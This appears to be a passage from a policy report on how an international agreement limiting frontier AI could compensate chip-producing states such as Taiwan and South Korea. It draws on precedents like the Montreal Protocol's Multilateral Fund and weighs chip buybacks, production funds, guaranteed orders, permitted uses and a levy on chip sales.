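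In *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) comes closer to promising payment to states. He proposes that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips to states that do not join. In his plan, "benefit-sharing compensates states for the costs associated with safety regulation and nonproliferation". The benefits could be cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash.

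However, most of this would go to poorer members in the Global South, and the states that gain most from advanced AI would have to contribute. O'Keefe counts Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the allies whose hold on the supply chain makes the plan possible, but they could end up paying into the scheme. He does offer them influence, through procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. He leaves open how the scheme would be funded.

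Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. States could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. Much of the report concerns low- and middle-income countries, which they define as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. Malaysia, a host state, would fall within that limit, but Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates would not. Dennis and colleagues also describe benefits as a way to win support for export controls, which is closer to what a chip-producing state would offer in return for compensation.

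Other work covers incentives more briefly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, concludes that security agreements often offer members clear benefits for joining or staying. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also describes a penalty under which states that met the standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that did not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses how to encourage participation and treats control of compute as a tool for the agreements themselves.

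*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would probably already fear a catastrophe. This may be reasonable for the United States and China, which would start the negotiations. But a producer that joins under pressure from both may not share that fear, and would then care more about compensation.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for paying states to give up an industry. Richer members finance a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of compliance in developing countries. The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

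The Fund pays "incremental cost", the difference between what a firm spends because of the Protocol and what it would have spent anyway. The UN Environment Programme's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* tells assessors to choose the most cost-effective option and avoid counting a cost twice. They must also consider whether existing plant could make something else, and how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues".

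Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using a banned coolant. The replacement coolant adds $200,000 to the factory's costs in the first year, and the new equipment saves $100,000 in electricity, so the incremental cost is $1.1 million. If foreign investors from rich countries own 40 per cent of the factory, the Fund deducts their share and pays $660,000. It pays nothing for lost profit, because the factory can still sell refrigerators.

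The Fund has also paid for closing factories. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to shut down its production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and it released the money in stages after checks on output. In 2013 it agreed to pay up to $385 million for China to end production of HCFCs, a less harmful group of substitutes, by 2030. The Fund set dates after which new capacity would not qualify, to stop firms from building factories in order to be paid for closing them.

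The *Replenishment Report* (2023), from the environmental law group IGSD, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its Multilateral Fund. Developing countries were due to eliminate CFCs by 2010, and their reported production fell almost to zero. Scientists later detected new emissions of one CFC that had begun in eastern China after 2012. These fell again once the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. So even a paid phase-out needed outside monitoring. Air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away could reveal an illegal CFC plant, but a hidden chip cluster leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for its heat, power lines and suppliers.

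The Fund's cost has been modest. Before 2023, donors provided an average of about $500 million every three years. According to CSRwire, the total for 2003 to 2005 was $573 million, of which $474 million was new money and the rest was unspent contributions, interest and other income. The Fund has granted $4.5 billion since the early 1990s, slightly less than Taiwan's government would receive in one quarter from TSMC's high-performance computing business at the 15 per cent share estimated earlier.

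The rules would also exclude most of TSMC's loss. Foreign investors own most of the firm, and the Fund reduces grants to firms that have foreign owners or export to rich countries. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, has followed the Protocol voluntarily without the Fund's money. South Korea has also done without that money, although it counts as a developing country under the Protocol. Both exported refrigerators and electronics, and the Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed outside. The threat to their exports probably did more to secure their compliance than any grant could have.

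Compensation can also be paid more than once. A UNEP document for the 2025 meeting of the Protocol's members says that firms that replaced a banned chemical with one that has since been restricted can qualify for a second conversion grant. A chip maker that redesigned its products to meet one threshold would have a similar argument when the threshold fell. Scher and colleagues expect their threshold to change as AI methods improve.

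### Oil exporters and climate policy

Oil exporters have asked for compensation on a scale closer to the chip industry's, but have received almost none. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, members must consider the needs of countries that depend on income from fossil fuels, including through funding and insurance. Diplomats call climate policies that reduce this income "response measures". Before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, proposed a compensation fund. In 2009 Saudi Arabia again argued that rich countries that cut their oil use should pay the producers.

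Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised only to strive to minimise the harm. In 2001 governments created a climate fund with a section for helping fossil-fuel economies diversify, but donors gave it almost nothing. Later conferences added a forum and a committee of experts. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, members are to take the exporters' concerns "into consideration", which resembles the right to consult in Article 50.

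The exporters had a weak case for compensation based on need. In 2009 the International Energy Agency calculated that OPEC would earn $23 trillion between 2008 and 2030 even under strong climate policies, about four times as much as in the previous 23 years. The exporters also had little power to block the policies, since importing countries could burn less oil without Saudi consent.

If an agreement limited only AI training, chip producers might have no more bargaining power than oil exporters had. The United States and China could restrict their own AI companies without consulting Taiwan, even though those companies might then buy fewer chips. A limit on chip production would give Taiwan and South Korea more bargaining power, because inspectors would have to enter their factories.

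Ecuador's request for voluntary money also failed. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half the expected income. It had received about $13 million by 2013, when it abandoned the plan. Donors have paid for specific conversion projects with a set price and end date, but have resisted replacing an industry's income.

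### Five ways to pay

| Option | Who would pay | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Buying surplus chips | The owners' governments, or a common fund | Serial numbers, storage and destruction |
| Production fund | Member states, on an agreed scale | Factory output against the limit |
| Guaranteed orders for permitted chips | The governments placing the orders | The type and destination of each chip |
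| Shared access to AI services | AI companies or their governments | Whether the recipient keeps the agreement |
| Permitted uses | No treasury, but all members bear more risk | What the chips are computing |

Buying surplus chips would compensate their owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, so a million would have cost about $31 billion. Scher and colleagues propose that governments also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them and use them outside the system. They rate payment as very useful for finding clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, but of no particular use for finding domestic clusters of more than 10,000, which are easy to find anyway.

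Governments could recover some of the cost of buying chips by renting them out for permitted work. The United States did something similar with uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. Between 1993 and 2013 it bought 500 tonnes, which Russia had diluted into reactor fuel, and recovered much of the cost by selling the fuel to power companies.

The price is hard to set, because if governments announce that they will pay the market price for chips, firms can keep buying them until the agreement starts without risking a loss. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and an offer good enough to bring those chips into the open would also reward the smugglers. The purchases also wouldn't help TSMC or South Korea, which have already been paid for the chips.

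A production fund would help them directly by paying for output below an agreed baseline. As the Korean example showed, the size of the loss depends heavily on which baseline the members choose. Negotiators could exclude capacity built after a fixed date, as the ozone fund does. The formula would also have to subtract gains from higher prices, since a partial limit on output could leave chip makers better off.

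In Scher and colleagues' draft, members may limit annual production and must halt it at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. The fund should pay nothing to a factory that closes because its government refuses inspectors, or it would be paying for the refusal. But a factory that closes because the inspectors lack working equipment has a fair claim to compensation.

Guaranteed orders would keep a factory busy with chips that the agreement allows. Governments could guarantee chip makers sales of at least one million permitted chips a year at $10,000 each. If private buyers took 700,000, governments would buy the other 300,000 for $3 billion. If private buyers took them all, governments would pay nothing. Donors made a similar commitment in 2009, when they set aside $1.5 billion to buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries.

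This depends on telling permitted chips from forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues say that today's AI chips are recognisable by their large memory and specialised circuits, and that slow connections between chips can make the chips unsuitable for large training runs. But chips that run finished models can usually help train new ones if their owner connects enough of the chips. Governments might also end up storing hardware that nobody wants.

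The draft would make orders harder to sustain, because it restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Customers replace working chips mainly because newer ones are faster. Without faster chips, they would wait until the old ones wore out, and ASML would sell less to factories that had no new process to adopt. An order guarantee for chip makers alone would therefore leave out the Netherlands and Japan.

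Shared access to AI services has an advantage over chips or money because the provider can stop it. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep computing hardware or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would lose access to a service the day it left. This gives a neighbour a continuing reason to comply, which a grant already spent does not.

Access to AI services is worth little as compensation to a state that can already buy it. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use the main AI services, and that market forces might spread the benefits anyway. They also warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones, or withdraw them once a recipient depends on them. Reserved capacity for public services might suit Malaysia, but it would do little for South Korea, whose problem would be lost exports.

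Permitted uses are the closest parallel to Jordan's imports of Iraqi oil under sanctions. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing if the technical body approved and neither the United States nor China vetoed them. They would also let data centres keep running existing models. A host country could then keep earning rent from its data centres without compensation from abroad.

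Jordan's case suggests how to write such an exception. The 661 Committee set no quantity or end date for the oil and did not follow up on missing reports. An AI exception should name the workload, the number of chips and the expiry date, and somebody should compare the operator's reports with the site's electricity use. The comparison with Jordan is limited because its oil imports gave Iraq some extra money each year, while a training run hidden behind an exception could produce the system that the agreement exists to prevent. A wider exception would give more relief but increase that risk.

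### A levy on chip sales

Most of these options need a source of money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The deal showed that a government could demand a share of chip sales, but the money was to go to the state that imposed the controls, not to one that had lost trade because of them.

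The legal basis for the charge of 15 per cent of chip revenue was doubtful. The Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services the exporter used. A charge on revenue has the same defect. The export control law of 2018 also forbids fees for considering a licence application. Washington could answer that the firms had agreed to pay, or that some of the chips never leave an American state because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The second answer does not address the ban on licence fees.

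The firms had little reason to sue, since they wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no rule implementing the arrangement. In January 2026 the administration moved the charge from exports to imports by imposing a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, including those bound for China.

An international levy could avoid the constitutional problem if each importing country collected it. Scher and colleagues propose requiring members to register their large clusters and update the list every 90 days, so a tax office would already know where most of the chips were. Members could then pass the money to the producing states.

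The next table assumes that worldwide sales were $200 billion a year before an agreement, that prices stay the same, and that the producing states' own income falls by 15 per cent of any lost sales. The levy is also 15 per cent, by coincidence.

| Cut in sales | Levy raises | Producing states lose |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24bn | $6bn |
| 50% | $15bn | $15bn |
| 80% | $6bn | $24bn |
| 100% | nothing | $30bn |

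The levy works well under a mild limit, when producers need it least, but raises nothing during a complete halt. Members could build up a reserve by starting the levy before the restrictions. Collecting $30 billion a year for five years would cover five years of compensation during a full halt, but governments would have to leave the money unspent until then.

### The case against paying

Producers would share in the safety that an agreement brings. If Taiwan's government believed that a production halt reduced the yearly chance of national ruin by one percentage point, it would have good reason to accept the halt without payment. Taiwan's economy produces more than $800 billion a year. If ruin is valued as the loss of twenty years' output, a one-point reduction is worth $160 billion a year, which is more than TSMC's yearly revenue from high-performance computing at its recent rate. Taiwan's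 government also could not count on others to provide the safety while it went on selling, because the limit might fail without Taiwan.

This argument depends on how much a government believes the agreement would reduce the risk. A government that thought the reduction was a hundredth of that size would value the agreement at $1.6 billion a year, far less than it stood to lose. Governments also disagree about the danger, and one that privately accepts it still has reason to sound doubtful while negotiating compensation.

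Other demand might fill the gap, depending on the size of the restriction. TSMC also makes processors for phones and cars, and chip makers had other customers when the controls on China began. But high-performance computing provides most of TSMC's revenue, and phone makers are unlikely to want that much extra capacity at the same price. The ozone fund's assessors would also ask whether a factory had alternative uses. If a factory does find other work, the formula can deduct the income.

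Taxpayers elsewhere would reasonably object to replacing the large profits of rich firms such as TSMC. That is a good argument against paying shareholders, but a weaker one against supporting South Korea's public finances or a supplier's workers, who have no such profits to fall back on. Payments could go to retraining and unemployment insurance, leaving the firms to bear their own losses as they would after any change in the law.

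Paying a state because it can block an agreement also encourages other states to make the same threat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could ask for a great deal, and Japan and South Korea would notice what it received. Hungary's oil exemption shows what a state can gain from a veto. One response is to publish a single formula for all producers before negotiations begin, with smaller payments for states that join late. The Netherlands could still refuse to join, but everyone could see anything it gained beyond the formula.

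The Netherlands and Japan restricted their sales to China without any known payment, which is evidence that allies will accept a narrow limit in return for good relations with Washington. They would find a worldwide halt harder to accept, because their firms could not replace the lost sales elsewhere. A halt would be even harder for South Korea, which depends heavily on chip exports. South Korea might still join without a payment, but its government would have to explain to voters why the country should bear so much of the cost of making everyone safer.
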